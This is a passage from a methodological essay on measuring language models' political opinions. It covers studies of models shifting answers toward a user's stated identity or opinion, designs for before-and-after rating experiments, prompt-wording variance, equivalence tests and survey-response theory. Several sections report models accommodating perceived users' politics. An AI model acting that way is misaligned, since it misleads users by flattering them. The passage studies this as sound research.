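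Introducing the asker as a university researcher served as a control. It barely changed the answers, so the swing can't be a general reaction to any introduction. Two further conditions, which introduced the asker as a researcher at a progressive or a conservative think tank, produced the same lopsided pattern on a smaller scale.

### From the swing to an imagined asker

The swing shows that a stated asker matters. Törnberg and Schimmel also draw a conclusion about the usual case, in which the prompt doesn't describe the asker at all. Their argument has five premises:

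1. By default, all six models answer more like Democrats than Republicans.
2. Stating the asker's politics changes the answers to the same questions.
3. The conservative sentence changes them far more than the progressive one, as if the models had been answering a progressive all along.
4. The models that lean furthest left by default move furthest right for a conservative, so the lean doesn't behave like a fixed conviction.
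5. When asked, the models report that the default asker wants the Democratic answer.

The researchers conclude that the familiar left-leaning scores arise partly because models tailor their answers to an asker they take to be an academic with left-leaning expectations. They don't claim that the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt, and they doubt that anyone can write one.

The first premise is solid, even though the Political Compass Test works against it. Of the test's 62 statements, 36 are right-wing and only 20 are left-wing, so a model that agreed with all of them would score (36 − 20) / 62, or 0.26, to the right.

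The second is also well supported, though the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is slightly ambiguous. It describes the asker, but a model might treat it as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Some of the swing could therefore be role play, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes.

### Little room on the left

Much of the asymmetry could arise because the share of questions the models answered more like Democrats had less room to rise than to fall. That share started at 70 to 77 percent, so it could rise by at most 30 points but fall by 70 or more. Using the midpoint of each range, the progressive sentence raised the share from about 74 to 89 percent, nearly 60 percent of the possible increase. The conservative sentence lowered it from about 74 to 29 percent, just over 60 percent of the possible decrease. Measured this way,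 the two effects are about equal. Comparing log odds, another common way to allow for the limits of the scale, makes the rightward shift nearly twice as large as the leftward one.

The distance measure also has a limit, because a model that responded to a progressive asker by changing "agree" to "strongly agree" would appear to move away from Democrats. In the example above, a model that agrees is 0.27 from the Democrats, while one that strongly agrees is 0.33 away, because most Democrats don't strongly agree. This may be why the progressive sentence raised the share of Democratic-leaning answers by 10 to 17 points but hardly changed the average distance.

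The ratio of eight is also unstable because its denominator is close to zero. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs instead of using one, the models' distance from Democrats rose by 0.150 for the conservative and changed by 0.000 for the progressive, so no ratio can be calculated from those figures. The large rightward shift, by contrast, was almost identical in every version of the analysis.

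Törnberg and Schimmel accept that a limit of this kind explains the asymmetry, and use it to argue against the idea that training has made models resist conservative users. But this explanation also weakens their third premise, because a model that leans left for a different reason, such as its training data, and adjusts equally readily to everyone would show the same asymmetry. The asymmetry therefore can't show that the default answers were already accommodating somebody.

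### A correlation across six models

The fourth premise is based on a correlation of 0.80 between a model's default lean and how far it shifts for a conservative. With only six models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98, so it is slightly uncertain whether the two are related at all.

The correlation also comes partly from how the shift is calculated, as the final position minus the starting one. Suppose three models start at −1.2, −1.0 and −0.5, and all finish at 0.5. Their shifts are 1.7, 1.5 and 1.0, which correlate perfectly with how far left they started. The same pattern would appear if every model obeyed an instruction to give standard conservative answers, because they would all finish in about the same place and those that started furthest left would have moved furthest. Törnberg and Schimmel, however, write that if models were just following an instruction,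 the most left-leaning ones should resist it.

Törnberg and Schimmel give separate figures for each model on the 30 most partisan questions, which lets readers check how much the subtraction matters. On those questions, the default lean correlates at 0.83 with the size of the shift but only at 0.55 with how far right the model ends up. With only six models, a correlation of 0.55 is weak evidence of a relationship.

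Even a firm correlation would have other explanations. For example, some models may choose more extreme options than others. Those models would lean further by default and shift further for a conservative asker, even if they inferred nothing about the default asker.

### Asking the model about the asker

The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth premise. Using the same 30 questions, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which option "the person asking this question wants to hear", and then asked for their own answer. When the asker wasn't specified, the models picked the option most typical of Democrats 75 percent of the time and the one most typical of Republicans 11 percent of the time. They picked the Democratic option 87 percent of the time for a progressive asker and 19 percent of the time for a conservative one.

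In a separate test, the models described the person most likely to be asking. Of 353 descriptions, 94 percent mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or similar figure, and 91 percent gave the multiple-choice format as the clue.

These reports can't be taken at face value, and Törnberg and Schimmel treat them only as behaviour. The question presupposes that the asker wants a particular answer, so a model that had inferred no such wish would still have to name an option, and might name the one it was about to choose itself. Orne saw the same problem in people, whose guesses about an experiment's purpose may come from how they behaved in it. A model's Democratic lean could therefore be the cause of its report that the asker wants the Democratic answer, rather than a result of what it inferred about the asker.

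The descriptions also fit the conclusion less well than they first appear to. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models placed the default asker at 3.9 on average, very close to the middle. If they treated the asker as a centrist, it is unclear why they predicted that the asker would want Democratic answers.

A more direct test is to replace the supposed academic with somebody else. If the models lean left to suit an academic, they should lean left less for a retiree. Törnberg and Schimmel tried this with an "ordinary American", a retiree filling in a postal survey and a student doing civics homework. The average distance from Democrats changed by 0.035, 0.032 and −0.008 respectively, compared with 0.469 for the conservative on the same questions.

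Most of the small change for the ordinary American came from GPT-5. Its distance rose by 0.143, over a fifth of its shift for a conservative, while the average for the other five models was 0.013. GPT-5's default lean may therefore come partly from inferring that an academic is asking, although 30 questions aren't many. The other models show little sign of this. However, the ordinary American and the retiree were still answering a survey, so the models might still have inferred that a researcher was behind it.

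Telling the models that a university researcher is asking doesn't settle the matter either, because the answers would stay the same whether the models had already assumed an academic was asking or ignored a sentence with no political content. Researchers could separate these explanations by leaving out the asker's identity and stating only which answer the asker expects. If that moved the default answers as much as the sentence identifying the asker as conservative did, expectations would be enough to explain the lean.

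### Who the user is and what the user thinks

A user can reveal an identity, such as being a conservative, or an opinion on the question. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (August 2026), Fu, Meng and colleagues tested the two separately. They gave 13 models short news items with evidence for both sides of 450 political dilemmas and asked for an opinion on each. The prompt described the user's political type, included a first-person argument for one side, did both, or did neither. Three models, two of them among the 13, then scored each reply from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

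All 13 models shifted their answers towards the politics of the described user, even when the user had expressed no opinion on the issue. Most also shifted towards a stated opinion, but the models that reacted most to the user's description tended to react least to a stated opinion, and vice versa. This table shows the average score with a right-wing cue minus the average with a left-wing one.

| Model | Cue is the user's identity | Cue is the user's opinion |
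|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi moved against the user's stated opinion. A test that used only opinions would have missed how strongly the model responds to identity. The rankings on the two measures had a correlation of −0.76, strong enough across 13 models to make a true correlation of zero unlikely.

The two effects didn't simply add up. When the prompt included both kinds of information, the average shift ranged from 3.8 to 7.1 points across models, while the separate shifts summed to between 6.6 and 10.5. When the two conflicted, identity sometimes had the stronger effect. Kimi, for example, moved 6.9 points to the right for a "Committed Conservative" who had argued for the left-wing side.

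Identity and opinion are not fully separated. Fu and colleagues' profiles, taken from a Pew study, include policy views. The one for "Faith and Flag Conservatives" mentions restrictive views on abortion and a preference for military strength over diplomacy, so a model that sees it before a question about military spending has more or less been told the user's opinion. Törnberg and Schimmel's single sentence tests identity more purely. The scoring is also rough, because the judges' scores correlated at only 0.63 with human ratings in a check of 100 replies that followed both kinds of cue.

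Users may find it harder to notice when a model accommodates their identity than when it accommodates their stated opinion. The judges found that 18 percent of replies treated one position as the only defensible one when the prompt gave no information about the user. This share rose to 38 percent when the prompt stated the user's opinion, but only to 30 percent when it stated the user's identity.

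### The same pattern in Brazil

In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models in Portuguese on 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. They either left the system prompt empty or used it to tell the model that it was talking to a user who identified with the left or the right. This wording is much harder than Törnberg and Schimmel's to mistake for an instruction to play a conservative.

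The models rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The score for each pair is the right-wing statement's rating minus the left-wing statement's, so it ranges from −4 to 4. A model that agrees equally with everything scores 0, so a general tendency to agree can't be mistaken for a political lean.

Across 47,376 answers, all 21 models shifted towards the user's side. Most started on the left but ended up on the right when the user was right-wing. The shifts were largest on the economy and security, and smallest on democratic institutions and on corruption and justice. Answers varied little when questions were repeated, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on this eight-point scale even in the least stable case, so more runs would not have revealed these shifts.

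Most models again moved further for right-wing users than for left-wing ones. Soares and colleagues suggest this may be because language models wrote the test statements, and the right-wing statements may have been harder to agree with. That would lower the default scores and leave more room for a shift to the right. Grok 4.1 Fast was the only model that didn't start on the left, and it was one of the few that moved further left than right. A limit on how far left the scores can go would produce this pattern, though a single model is weak evidence for it.

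### What a request for praise reveals

These three studies covered policies and political statements, but the same problem can arise when a model rates a politician before and after a manipulation. A request for an essay praising a president may signal that the requester hopes to hear good things about her. The rating could then rise even if the essay's arguments had no effect. In the Putin experiment, for example, the researchers stated in the free-choice prompt which kind of essay they needed. Having the user supply the essay doesn't solve this, because a user who pastes in praise of a leader looks like an admirer.

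Subtracting one condition from another usually removes the effect of the asker, who is the same in both. Here, though, the asker's apparent wishes change along with the essay. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes the general problem that when a researcher changes one thing in a prompt, a model may respond as if other, unstated things have changed too.

Asking for the rating twice in one conversation adds another cue. Orne remarked that if a test comes before and after some treatment, "even the dullest college student" realises that the experimenter expects a change.

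A researcher can separate the effect of the request from that of the essay by varying the two independently. The figures below are invented average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Essay about the bell curve | Essay praising the president |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher expresses no preference | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Researcher asks for praise | 3.8 | 4.4 |

A researcher who ran only the top-left and bottom-right conditions would find a rise of 1.0 and probably attribute all of it to the essay. The other two conditions show that the request alone produces a rise of 0.4 and the essay alone 0.7. These add up to 1.1, slightly more than the combined effect, so the essay adds 0.7 without the request and 0.6 with it.

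In the bottom-left condition, the researcher asks for praise but the model never writes it. The prompt could ask for a favourable essay, then say that another writer has already supplied one and ask for an essay about the bell curve instead. This should all be in one message, because a model that can reply in between may start listing the president's achievements. A model that reasons before answering might still list some of them in its reasoning.

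In the top-right condition, the model writes the praise without being told what anyone wants. The prompt could say that a coin toss decided which side the model must argue, and that the researcher needs equal numbers of essays for and against. A model might still infer a preference, so the researcher should check by asking an open question, such as "What do you think this study is about?", in separate conversations. Asking before the rating in the same conversation could create the expectation that the researcher wants to measure.

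Another option is to have the model write a favourable essay, but say in the prompt that the researcher expects writers to become more critical of the president afterwards. If the rating still rises as much as usual, compliance with that expectation can't be the reason. If the rating falls, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may be complying with the expectation or reacting against an obvious attempt to influence it. Orne thought people sometimes overcorrect when they notice what an experimenter wants, and Kimi's replies moved against users' opinions.

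The researcher should therefore also test the stated expectation with an essay that can't change the rating by itself. Woodley and colleagues used flashing images for this purpose with people, and an essay about the bell curve would work for a model. Some conversations would include a prediction that ratings will rise after the essay, some a prediction that they will fall, and some no prediction. Because the essay never mentions the president, any difference between the ratings would come from the prediction.

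Orne also suggested describing an experiment to people without running it and asking them to respond as though they had taken part. This requires a separate group of volunteers, but a model can be tested in new conversations. If the model reads a description of the essay task and predicts a rating of 4.4, matching the real result, it could have produced that result by working out what the researcher expected. The match wouldn't prove that it did, especially if the model's training data included published experiments of the same kind.

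Finally, the researcher can vary whether the person asking for the rating supports the president, opposes the president or gives no political information. The results for each group should stay separate. If supporters get an average rating of 6 and opponents get 2, the overall average of 4 is a rating that neither group receives. The essay may also affect the groups differently, since a model that already gives supporters a 6 can raise its rating by only one point.

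## Telling a real shift from noise: a worked study design

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether writing a favourable essay about a president raises a model's rating of her. In each run, the model writes an essay and then answers four questions about the president on scales from 1 to 7, and the researcher averages the four answers into one score. In half the runs the essay praises the president, and in the other half it is about the bell curve. (Separating the essay's effect from that of the request for praise takes the extra conditions described in the last section.)

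### Three parts of a measured shift

The researcher prepares several wordings. Each wording is a complete set of prompts, with one way of requesting the essay and one way of asking the four questions, and she uses each of them in both conditions. For one wording, the measured shift is the average score after praise minus the average score after the bell-curve essay. It has three parts:

measured shift = true average shift + wording part + repeat noise

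The true average shift is what she would find if she ran every acceptable wording an unlimited number of times. The wording part is how far the shift under this particular wording differs from that average, and more runs don't reduce it. Repeat noise is the error from doing only r runs per condition. A rise that a wording causes equally in both conditions cancels out, so it doesn't appear in the formula.

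Let W be the standard deviation of the shift across wordings and s the standard deviation of scores from repeated runs of the same prompt. The average of r runs has a variance of s²/r. The difference between two such averages has twice that, 2s²/r, because the noise in the two conditions is independent. The wording part adds W². Averaging the shifts from k wordings divides the total by k:

variance of the estimated shift = W²/k + 2s²/(kr)

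The standard error is the square root of the variance. This example uses invented values, W = 0.4 and s = 0.5, though the value of s is close to the 0.48 that GPT-4o showed on the question about Putin's overall leadership.

With one wording and 150 runs per condition, repeat noise adds 2 × 0.25 / 150, or 0.0033, to the variance. A researcher who considered only repeats would report the square root of that, 0.06, as the standard error. But wording adds another 0.16 to the variance, which raises the standard error for the question in general to 0.40. Using ten wordings with 15 runs each takes the same number of conversations and lowers the variance to 0.016 + 0.0033, for a standard error of 0.14.

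| Wordings | Runs of each, per condition | Total runs per condition | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 30 | 150 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 15 | 150 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 150 | 1,500 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 5 | 150 | 0.09 |

The 0.06 correctly measures how precisely she knows the shift, but only under that one wording. *New Report*, from the US government's standards agency, NIST, makes the same distinction for benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions used to score models. It separates a model's accuracy on the benchmark's questions from its accuracy on all similar questions, which has a wider margin of error. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

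Extra runs of a single wording make the result more misleading if someone takes it for the average shift across wordings. With one wording and 15 runs per condition, a 95 percent interval based on repeat noise alone would contain the true average shift about 58 percent of the time. With 150 runs it would do so 22 percent of the time, and with 1,500 runs only 7 percent, because the interval narrows around the shift for that wording instead of the average. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same pattern in real data, where models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. Intervals based on a single judge and prompt contained the target value about as often as they should with 100 comparisons, but only 78 percent of the time with 2,000.

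The Putin experiment used one wording and 150 runs per condition, as in the first row of the table. If W were 0.4 there too, the 0.72-point rise in the leadership rating after a freely chosen positive essay would be less than twice its standard error, but nobody has measured W for that task. The essay also had a large effect in all 12 pilot studies, which covered several questions and three leaders, so the direction of its effect is well supported.

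The extra effect of free choice is much less certain. It added 0.21 points on the same question. Estimating it takes four groups of runs, so the variance from repeat noise is 4s²/r. Even if the effect of choice varied across wordings by only 0.2 points, its standard error with one wording would be √(0.04 + 0.0067), or 0.22, about as large as the effect.

### What the ten wordings show

The researcher can calculate the standard error without knowing W in advance. Suppose the shifts under her ten wordings are −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. Their average is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 0.44, so the standard error is 0.44 / √10, or 0.14, which includes both kinds of noise. With only ten wordings, the 95 percent interval extends 2.26 standard errors on each side rather than the usual 1.96, so it runs from 0.28 to 0.92. If she had used only one wording, she might have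 reported a shift of 1.3 points or concluded that the essay had no effect, depending on which wording she chose.

She can also estimate W. The variance of the ten shifts is 0.196, of which repeat noise accounts for 2 × 0.25 / 15, or 0.033. The remaining 0.162 is her estimate of W², so W is about 0.4.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) traces discussion of this problem in psychology to Clark, who described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. If people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, those particular nouns may have been easy to read, and testing another thousand people on the same words won't reveal that. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* adds that the usual sample size calculations give wrong answers for such studies because they ignore variation between the materials.

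The opposite mistake is to run each wording once and treat the result as typical. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that this can make prompts look more influential than they are. With one run per condition, the shifts in the example would have a standard deviation of √(0.16 + 0.5), or 0.81, and using that figure as W would overestimate W by a factor of two.

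### Choosing wordings and runs

For a fixed number of conversations, using more wordings always reduces the total noise in the formula, because the repeat noise depends only on the total, kr. By the formula alone, the best design would be 150 wordings with one run each, but it is hard in practice to write that many prompts that really ask the same thing.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) recommends six to ten wordings. The tutorial is about scoring language learners' emails, but its method applies to any rating. The researcher first fixes what the scale measures, then varies only what shouldn't matter, such as the order of the descriptions or the output format, and has two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent. Wordings that change the meaning inflate W, while ten nearly identical ones make it too small and hide variation that other researchers would run into.

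In Kishore's simulated data, running one prompt five times instead of once raises the reliability of a score only from 0.74 to 0.78. Four calls spread over two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88. These gains depend on the variances Kishore put into the simulation, so the figures can't be carried over to ratings of politicians.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) came close to running each wording only once. For each combination of model, language and topic, it used ten different prompts drawn from 125 instead of repeating one prompt ten times. Setting the temperature to zero therefore changed little. However, the researchers could not separate the effect of one odd phrase from the effects of the broader features they had varied on purpose. Running each wording a few times, as in the example, avoids this problem.

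Wording doesn't always matter, so Messing recommends a small pilot study first. When models judged whether chatbot replies were safe, the wording of the judging prompt accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the variance in the average score, while the choice of judge accounted for 44 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, wording effects together accounted for 2.7 percent. But Messing had excluded one version of the MMLU prompt that didn't tell models to answer with a letter. Many replies to that version were cut off, and counting them as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70 percent. A low figure for wording therefore partly reflects how strictly the researcher defined acceptable wording.

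Guidance conflicts on how many runs to use. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, suggests anything from 5 to 100 runs, or continuing until the 95 percent interval around the average is narrow enough, such as 0.2 points either side on a five-point scale. With s = 0.5, a researcher using one prompt would reach that target after about 24 runs, but those runs would not measure how much answers vary between wordings. Lin also asks for a separate check across wordings, so the rule is not wrong, but it is easy to misapply. A researcher who wants a general result can apply the same rule to wordings, adding them until the interval for the average shift is narrow enough. She has to set the target width beforehand and ignore the size of the shift when deciding whether to stop.

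She should also use the pilot to discard wordings that produce refusals or unreadable answers. She shouldn't choose wordings by how large a shift they produce, because the final average would then be too high. The safest way to prevent this is to select them using only the bell-curve essay. Anyone who repeats the study should write new wordings, because a replication that reuses the original materials also reuses their quirks. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* makes this argument for experiments on people.

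### The control task and the comparison politician

The bell-curve essay shows what the ratings would be after any long piece of writing. If the researcher instead compared praise with a conversation in which the model had written nothing, they might mistake an effect of length for an effect of praise. But the bell-curve essay never mentions the president, so the study could add a third condition in which the model writes a neutral account of her career. This would show how much of the shift comes from the praise and how much from having just written about her. The pilot should confirm that the model still gives ratings after each control task, because GPT-4o refused every time in the API pilot after writing about the bell curve.

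The researcher also asks about a second politician, whose rating should not move. If the essay praising the president raises the president's rating by 0.6 and the second politician's by 0.2, it has probably made the model rate politicians in general somewhat higher, and only 0.4 of the rise is specific to the president. Because both ratings use the same ten wordings, the researcher can subtract the second politician's shift from the president's under each wording and calculate the standard error from the ten differences. The subtraction removes wording effects that the two politicians share.

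A minor foreign leader whom the model rates near the middle would be a good comparison politician. An ally of the president might rise for good reasons, and a rival might fall, since praise for one candidate can imply criticism of another. A politician whom the model already rates 6.8 has little room to rise. She should ask about the foreign leader in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the two ratings can't influence each other.

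### Order, versions and unreadable answers

If the model answers all four questions in one conversation, its first answer can influence the others. A fixed order would give the first question extra weight in every run, so one phrase in that question could dominate the average. Randomising the order spreads this influence evenly across the questions. Asking each question in a separate copy of the conversation, as Lehr and colleagues did, removes the influence.

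The four answers in each run follow the same essay, so 300 runs yield 1,200 answers but only 300 independent scores. Counting all 1,200 answers as independent is a mistake Lin calls pseudoreplication. In the worst case, where the four answers always move together, it would make the repeat noise in the average look half as large as it is. Averaging the four answers within each run, as in this example, avoids the problem. Lin notes that this gives the same result as more complex statistical models when every run has the same number of answers.

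The researcher also has to use the same model throughout. She should mix the conditions within each day, as in the Putin experiment, request a dated version of the model if the company offers one, and keep the settings fixed. Lin recommends a developer's API over a chat website because websites usually hide the exact version. That works for studying the model, but a researcher who wants to know what ordinary users see has to test the website and accept less control.

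*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, lists 14 items that studies using these models should report. These include the exact model version and date of access, the settings, the number of runs, the full prompts, whether memory was on, and any processing of the answers. A panel of 80 researchers voted on the list, and each item needed more than two-thirds support.

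Researchers have to set the rules for scoring answers before they collect the data. In the Putin experiment, the researchers had no rule for answers whose words and numbers disagreed, so they reported the results under every scoring method, which is the best remedy when no rule was set in advance. But scoring four questions in three ways (by words, by numbers and by their average) produces 12 tests. If the tests were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance 46 percent of the time. The true figure is lower because the tests overlap, but it is still well above 5 percent.

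The researcher's plan should say how she will handle ranges, refusals, contradictions and cut-off replies, and which comparison is the main one. Messing cites a 2025 re-evaluation by Baumann and colleagues of studies that used models to label texts. It found that someone could have reversed the direction of 68 percent of the statistically significant effects by choosing the model and prompt to suit the desired result.

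### Lin's six stages

Lin arranges choices like these into a six-stage workflow: define the goal, develop and test the measure, design the experiment, carry it out and document it, analyse the results, and report them within their limits. The goal determines how much evidence the later stages must provide. A researcher may use a model as a tool, describe its behaviour, use it to simulate people, or treat it as a model of how the mind works, and each use requires more evidence than the one before. The study of the president describes a model's behaviour. A claim that the model changes its ratings for the same reasons as people would fall under the fourth use and require evidence about what happens inside the model.

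Most before-and-after studies skip the second stage, in which the researcher checks the ratings before testing whether an essay moves them. The ratings should be consistent across runs and wordings, and they should correlate with related measures. For example, if the model rates one senator above another, it should also tend to describe the first more warmly. Lin suggests registering the plan for testing the measure first and the plan for the experiment afterwards, so that the researcher can revise the questions before she sees the experiment's result.

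Kishore proposes a less demanding minimum of estimating the sources of variance, comparing the model's scores with those of trained human raters, and checking for likely biases. The comparison with people works for learners' emails but not for the president, because no human rater can say what a model's own rating of her ought to be. Kishore's warning about bias applies to both. In the simulated data, the models gave longer emails higher scores than people did, yet every measure of reliability and agreement looked excellent. Similarly, if all ten wordings suggest that the researcher admires the president, the average over them will be precise but too high.

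Lin demonstrates the workflow on "LLM selfhood", the kind of conclusion Lehr and colleagues drew from the Putin ratings. Lin renames the measured property "self-referential response consistency" and limits the conclusion to how the model's answers changed under the tested prompts. The plainer name makes it harder to treat a result about ratings as evidence of a self.

*From Prompts to Constructs* points out that using identical wording in every condition gives the most control but may suit one condition or culture better than another. It recommends varying irrelevant features, such as the order and labels of the options, in the same way within every condition. In this study, half the wordings could put "very good" at 7 and the other half at 1. Averaging the two versions removes the effect of a preference for high numbers only if that preference is about equally strong in both.

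### Claims about more than one model

The steps so far concern one model, and the guidance differs most on how to handle several. Messing treats the chosen models as fixed, since researchers usually pick them for a reason and don't want to generalise to all models. For Kishore, the choice depends on the claim. In the simulated example, scores averaged over four prompts and three models have a reliability of 0.98 if the claim is only about how those three models score an email, but 0.93 if it is about models in general. Lin is stricter and regards results from fewer than five models as descriptive, with no basis for generalising. Feuerriegel and colleagues' panel left comparison with other models optional, because support for requiring it fell short of the two-thirds threshold.

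These positions conflict less once the researcher has stated her claim. If it is about GPT-4o, she needs to test only that model. If it is about language models in general, the model is the unit of analysis, and she needs one average shift from each. Suppose three models shift by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 points. The average is 0.6 and the standard error is 0.4 / √3, or 0.23. With only three models, the 95 percent interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, from −0.4 to 1.6, so she can't rule out an average shift of zero even though all three moved in the same direction. Ten models with the same average and spread would give an interval from about 0.3 to 0.9. That interval would still be too narrow if all the models received the same few wordings, because averaging across models doesn't remove a wording effect they share.

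### Testing for no shift

Answers about the comparison politician are supposed to stay the same, and sometimes stability is the main question, as when a company says that an update left its model's political answers unchanged. A non-significant difference doesn't establish stability. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that such a result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or noisy to detect one. If a non-significant difference were enough, a researcher who wanted to report stability could guarantee it by doing very few runs.

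An equivalence test reverses the usual assumption by presuming that the shift is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The researcher chooses the smallest shift that would matter, say 0.3 points in either direction. She then runs two one-sided tests to check whether the true shift is above −0.3 and whether it is below 0.3. If the data support both at the 5 percent level, she can call the shift negligible. In practice, she checks that the 90 percent confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3, using 90 percent because each test leaves 5 percent at one end.

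The table applies this to four invented results, each with 15 runs per wording and condition.

| Wordings | Average shift | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.28 to 0.92 | 0.34 to 0.86 | A shift large enough to matter |
| 10 | 0.10 | −0.21 to 0.41 | −0.15 to 0.35 | Undecided |
| 20 | 0.10 | −0.11 to 0.31 | −0.07 to 0.27 | Negligible |
| 60 | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.26 | 0.06 to 0.24 | A real shift, but negligible |

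The second and third rows have the same average shift, and neither differs significantly from zero, but only the third supports a claim of stability. In the last row, the shift differs significantly from zero but is too small to matter. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a study of how repetition affects people's agreement with opinions, allowed for this outcome by running both kinds of test.

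The margin determines the result, so researchers have to set it in advance and justify it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared eight top-scoring models using a margin of 5 percentage points, because the gap between them and the next group was 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reported the smallest margin that each result would have passed. It rightly treats these margins as limits on how large an effect could be, not as proof of equivalence. One was 0.427, which the researchers considered too wide to be evidence of no effect.

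*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), the standard introduction for psychologists, shows how to set margins in standardised units such as Cohen's d. For a single model, setting the margin in scale points is safer. A higher temperature would make the answers vary more, which would widen a margin set in standard deviations and let a larger shift count as negligible.

Equivalence tests are also limited when they use a single wording. With one wording, 150 runs per condition and a measured shift of 0.10, a 90 percent interval based on the variation between repeated runs goes from about 0.01 to 0.19. This result easily passes the equivalence test, but it shows stability only under that wording.

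A model that answers 4 about everyone would also pass every time, so the researcher needs to show that a model's ratings can change before calling them stable. She could give the model a news report that the president has been convicted of taking bribes, and check that the rating falls.

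## Whether self-reported opinions are stable enough to study

A researcher with enough wordings and an equivalence test can show that a model's rating of a president is stable. But when researchers have varied the wording, models' answers have often changed, and a sceptic can argue from this that there was never an opinion to measure:

1. An opinion stays the same when someone asks about it in a different but equivalent way.
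2. Models' answers often change when researchers do this.
3. So the answers don't report opinions.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call the general form of this argument the robustness strategy. They compare it to a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests, which leads the tutor to suspect that she cheated or memorised the answers. Similarly, if a trivial change to the prompt changes what a model says about a senator, something other than an opinion of the senator may be producing its answers.

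### The same test for people

People's answers to a survey question often depend on what they were asked before it. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a Cold War experiment in which 37 percent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. Interviewers first asked another group whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured, and 73 percent of that group were then willing to admit communist reporters.

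Answers also change when the question and its surroundings stay the same. In January and June 1980, interviewers asked the same 830 or so Americans whether the country should try hard to get along with Russia. Only about half gave the same answer both times, compared with the roughly 30 percent expected by chance, and about 13 percent switched to the opposite side. Some may have changed their minds, but Zaller and Feldman cite studies with three or more interviews which suggest that nearly all such instability is random.

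If the first premise is right, many people have no opinion on relations with Russia. The political scientist Philip Converse similarly argued in 1964 that large parts of the electorate have no meaningful beliefs even about long-running controversies, and that they politely pick an answer almost at random. Political scientists call these answers non-attitudes.

In Converse's data, about 65 percent of people chose the same side of a typical issue in successive interviews. We would see the same result if 30 percent of people had fixed opinions and the other 70 percent answered by tossing a coin each time, because half of the coin-tossers would repeat their earlier answer by chance (0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65).

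Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated how much noise vague questions and answer options add, and found that it explained nearly all the inconsistency. On this view, people have steady attitudes that surveys record badly. If everyone had a fixed side and reported it correctly 77 percent of the time, the same 13 in 20 would give matching answers both times (0.77² + 0.23² = 0.65).

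A third interview doesn't help to choose between these simplified versions, since both predict that 47.5 percent of people will pick the same side all three times. Ten interviews would help, because about 30 percent of people would give ten matching answers if Converse were right, and about 8 percent if Achen were. But people who heard the same question ten times would remember their earlier answers, and if the interviews were spread over a longer period, some would really change their minds.

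### Whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman reject both explanations. Converse's followers say some attitudes are more "crystallized" than others, but they can measure crystallization only by the stability it is supposed to explain. Achen's "measurement error" often makes up half or more of the variation in answers, and nobody has said what it consists of.

Their own theory has three axioms. The first is that most people hold considerations, or reasons to favour one side, on both sides of most issues. The second is that people answer a question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment. The third is that which considerations come to mind is partly chance, but people are more likely to recall those they have thought about recently.

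One teacher surveyed in May said the government should spend more because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Both answers were sincere, but they were based on different considerations.

Suppose a voter has six reasons to favour more spending and four to oppose it, and each time she is asked, she goes with the first one that occurs to her. She will give the same answer in two interviews 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). With nine reasons on one side and one on the other, the figure is 82 percent. So someone with many thoughts about an issue can still give unstable answers if those thoughts are evenly balanced.

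To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 survey that asked people about government jobs, public services and aid to Black Americans. Just after answering, half the respondents explained what had gone through their minds. Between 36 and 48 percent of them showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue. The other half had to discuss the main ideas in the question before answering, and about three quarters of them showed some ambivalence.

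The remarks people made just after answering correlated with their answers at about 0.7. This fits the theory, but people could also have been justifying the answers they had just given. Remarks made beforehand correlated at only about 0.4, though Zaller and Feldman attributed much of the difference to errors in recording the answers.

They still accept much of the sceptic's conclusion, writing that most survey answers don't reveal a "true attitude" that existed before the question. But they don't regard the answers as meaningless, because the answers depend on considerations a person holds, and researchers can study those.

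### How stable people's ratings of politicians are

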